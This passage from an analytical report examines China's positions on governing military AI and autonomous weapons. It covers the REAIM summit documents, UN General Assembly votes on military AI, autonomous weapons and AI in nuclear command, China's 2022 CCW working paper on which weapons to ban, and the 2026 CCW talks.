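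This explanation fits the order of events better than the others, because China stopped endorsing the texts when they became more specific. It also fits a remark by Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the A Coruña process. Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing "more concrete policies", though the Reuters article does not name China as one of them.

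Its weak point is that the documents would have restricted China very little. Neither is binding, and the Seoul Blueprint explicitly protects research. China itself has called for risk assessment, training and human control. In March 2026 its defence ministry repeated that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, as Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports.

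However, endorsing the 2026 Pathways to Action would have made China's conduct easier for outsiders to question. They could ask whether it had appointed a responsible officer or shared its method for reviewing new weapons, and China publishes very little about its reviews. Even a government that agreed with the document's principles could decline to endorse it for this reason. The reason applies less to the Seoul Blueprint, whose endorsers mostly affirmed principles and promised further talks.

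In A Coruña, Brekelmans described the general problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves if their adversaries do not. That could apply to both China and the United States in 2026. In Seoul, however, the United States endorsed the text, so China could have endorsed it too, knowing that its main rival had accepted the same terms.

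## How China votes and negotiates at the United Nations

If China declined the last two summit documents because it wants the United Nations to make the rules, its votes and proposals there should reflect that preference. In the General Assembly, China has voted for the broad resolutions on military AI but abstained on narrower ones about autonomous weapons and about AI in nuclear command. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it has proposed a ban that would cover very few autonomous weapons.

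### What China means by a central role for the UN

China wants governments to do the negotiating. Companies and researchers may advise them, as the 2021 position paper allowed, but China is wary of giving outsiders a larger role. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told the First Committee that a new UN mechanism on cybersecurity should handle outside participants in a way that avoids "any disruption to the substantive discussions". That remark was about cybersecurity, but in the same speech Shen also asked for "extensive consultation and cooperative governance" on military AI.

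The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) also calls for all countries to have an equal right to join arms control talks and for developing countries to have a stronger voice. The REAIM summits do not meet this standard, because the organisers left Russia out of the first two.

China's demand for consensus is less clear. Consensus in the CCW gives every member a veto, and Shen was equally strict about the cybersecurity mechanism, saying that consensus there allowed "no exception". On military AI, China has often used looser phrases such as "broad consensus", which a large majority could satisfy. Its votes fit the looser meaning, because it has supported a resolution that both Russia and the United States opposed.

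It is also unclear how large a role China wants the UN to play in governing military AI. In 2025, China's delegation called the UN the "main channel" for conventional arms control. But in June 2026, Shen asked only that it play an "appropriate role" on military AI, according to Fudan University's English summary of the speech.

China accepts majority votes on the General Assembly's non-binding resolutions, but wants any treaty on autonomous weapons to be negotiated in the CCW, where it can block one.

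### The votes in the General Assembly

| Resolution | Yes–no–abstain | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (First Committee vote) | 164–5–8 | Abstained | In favour |
| Military AI, 79/239, 2024 | Adopted | In favour | In favour |
| Military AI, 80/58, 2025 | 167–5–5 | In favour | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 80/57, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 80/23, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |

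The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

China supported both general resolutions, which REAIM's founders sponsored. But the 2025 resolution, like the Call to Action, was easy to support because it required little of any military. It set up three days of informal talks in Geneva and urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI.

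The UN General Assembly went further in the third paragraph of its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, calling on the members of the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives separate results for this paragraph. In the Assembly, 138 states supported it, 5 opposed it and 14 abstained, twice as many as abstained on the whole resolution.

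China explained its votes on autonomous weapons and on nuclear command to the First Committee. Reaching Critical Will lists both explanations but does not summarise them. The best guide to China's reasoning on autonomous weapons is the statement on conventional weapons that its delegation had made shortly before. In it, China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and wanted states to agree first on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. China therefore probably thought it was too early for a resolution that pointed towards negotiations. This explains less about its vote in 2023, when the CCW's experts had not yet begun to draft elements of an instrument.

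China's preference for the CCW does not by itself explain its abstention. India (2025) told the First Committee that it also considered the CCW the appropriate forum, but it voted for the resolution and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. India had voted against the 2023 text. China abstained both times, even though the 2025 resolution sent the work back to the CCW.

Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports that the number of states in favour in the General Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but does not say how China voted in 2024. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total for October 2026 but does not show how China voted. China's abstentions in 2023 and 2025 therefore do not establish an unbroken pattern.

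### The nuclear resolution

Mexico introduced the resolution on AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This demand and the Seoul Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons both go further than the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden.

China abstained, while the other four permanent members of the Security Council (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against the resolution. In the same session, China more firmly opposed another nuclear resolution, on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, as one of only five states to vote against it.

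Some governments that accepted the aim of the AI resolution disliked its wording. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but thought that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, and that one passage confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. Egypt complained that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to support the resolution despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground.

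China may have abstained because it had objections like Japan's or Switzerland's, or because it wanted to keep AI in its warning and communications systems free of outside demands. The abstention is also compatible with its promise to keep humans in charge of the decision to launch.

### China's own resolution

China sometimes proceeds without consensus when it has a majority. Since 2021 it has put forward a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. Shen told the First Committee in 2025 that the resolution urges countries to lift "undue export control measures". This repeats the demand about trade barriers in the 2021 position paper. The resolution concerns civilian access to technology more than the conduct of armies.

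The First Committee approved the resolution for the fourth time in the autumn of 2026, according to the Hindi service of China Radio International (2026), a state broadcaster, and the full Assembly adopted it again in December. China Radio International's Korean service, in a report credited to CGTN, described overwhelming support in the December vote and quoted the Foreign Ministry's view that technological barriers go against the will of the people. Shen had also said that China wanted to develop guiding principles on peaceful uses. China can thus use the Assembly to gather support from developing countries against export controls, even if the governments that impose them object.

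### The United States turns against the UN resolutions

The United States voted for the first general resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the second in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the second.

In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over AI and American "warfighters", and called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. It also said that it set the "gold standard" for the use of AI and welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN.

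The resolution only arranged a discussion, so the objection was to what it might lead to. The American offer to talk elsewhere also proved limited. Three months later, the United States declined the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, which was non-binding and outside the UN.

The talks that the resolution arranged took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices and notes that the United States did not attend. Experts described current military uses of AI, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave commanders less time to think and put more civilians at risk.

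The participants considered several responses, including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next.

Shen spoke on the first day. According to Fudan University's summary, he called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend" and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. The summary does not show whether China favoured any of the measures under discussion. By attending, China supported the UN process more visibly than the United States did. But the talks fell short of the "universal participation" that Shen asked for, because the United States, the country with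 which China most needs an agreement, did not attend.

### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China's most detailed proposal on weapons is the working paper it gave the CCW's expert group in August 2022. In it, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It suggested modeling the ban on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, a binding treaty that outlaws a narrow class of lasers.

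China proposed to ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined as those that have all five characteristics on a list. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. One that carries an explosive charge and attacks enemy radars without human approval would still fall outside the ban if its operator could call it back at any time and its software did not change during the mission.

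| Characteristic | China's description | The recallable munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Sufficient lethal charge and means | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, if the operator supervises it |
| Impossible to terminate | No way to stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only radars |
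| Evolution | Learns and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No |

Because people can recall this weapon, China's ban would not cover it, whatever the answers to the other four questions. It could count as acceptable if people kept it under control and it complied with the law of war, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

If the manufacturer removed the recall function and nobody supervised the munition after launch, it would meet the first three criteria. China's ban would still not cover it, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. It would not be acceptable either, because China says humans must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. The working paper does not explain how states should treat a weapon that falls between the two categories. It is also unclear about a munition that has a recall function but loses its radio link to enemy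 jamming.

This is why critics say the prohibited category is nearly empty. To be prohibited, a weapon would have to kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop and develop in ways its makers did not expect. Few commanders would want one, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Mako's objection that the definition leaves out many systems now in development is therefore well founded. China said its list was "not limited to" the five characteristics, but if a weapon had to meet every one, adding a sixth would shrink the category further.

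China anticipated some of this criticism in its working paper. It argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some stages of an attack without having indiscriminate effects, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and hinder peaceful uses of the technology. It also asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution. Under this approach, regulation would depend mainly on the rules for acceptable weapons. China wanted those rules to include training, self-restraint in research and human involvement throughout a weapon's life, but it left each country to choose its own measures and how to apply them. A state could therefore keep nearly all of its autonomous weapons and set its own rules for them.

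### The CCW talks in 2026

In 2023, the CCW's members asked their expert group to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced successive drafts. By September 2026, 76 states had backed the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership.

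China took part in the wider debate but does not seem to have led it. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists China among the speakers in May 2025. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries as the most active in the expert group's formal meetings in March 2026, and China is not among the 25 it names. Russia and the United States were among the five that spoke most often.

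AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group agreed in early September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The agreement covered the whole membership of the CCW, so China accepted it or at least did not block it. Løvold describes the group's report as heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Even so, the agreement weakened one of China's reasons for delay, because China had wanted states to settle on a description of the weapons before they negotiated.

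The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this work. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Over the week, supporters of a treaty gave way repeatedly to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the protocol with an "instrument" that could have binding and non-binding parts, and then left its legal force undecided. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still included a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone an hour and a half later, after Russia reportedly objected to them.

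The members now have two years to develop new rules, according to *AI arms safety* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The report names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents of a stronger agreement. Neither it nor Løvold's account mentions China in this context, so there is no basis for counting China among the states that weakened the text or those that fought for a protocol. China did let the final version through, because it is a member of the body and the body decides by consensus.

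That version is weaker than China's 2022 proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which was close to the "prohibitions and restrictions" removed from the draft. The result suits China in other ways, since any member can still block a binding rule and the timing of a treaty remains open. The last round of bargaining took place in private, and because Russia refused to negotiate, China did not have to say publicly whether it thought the conditions were mature.
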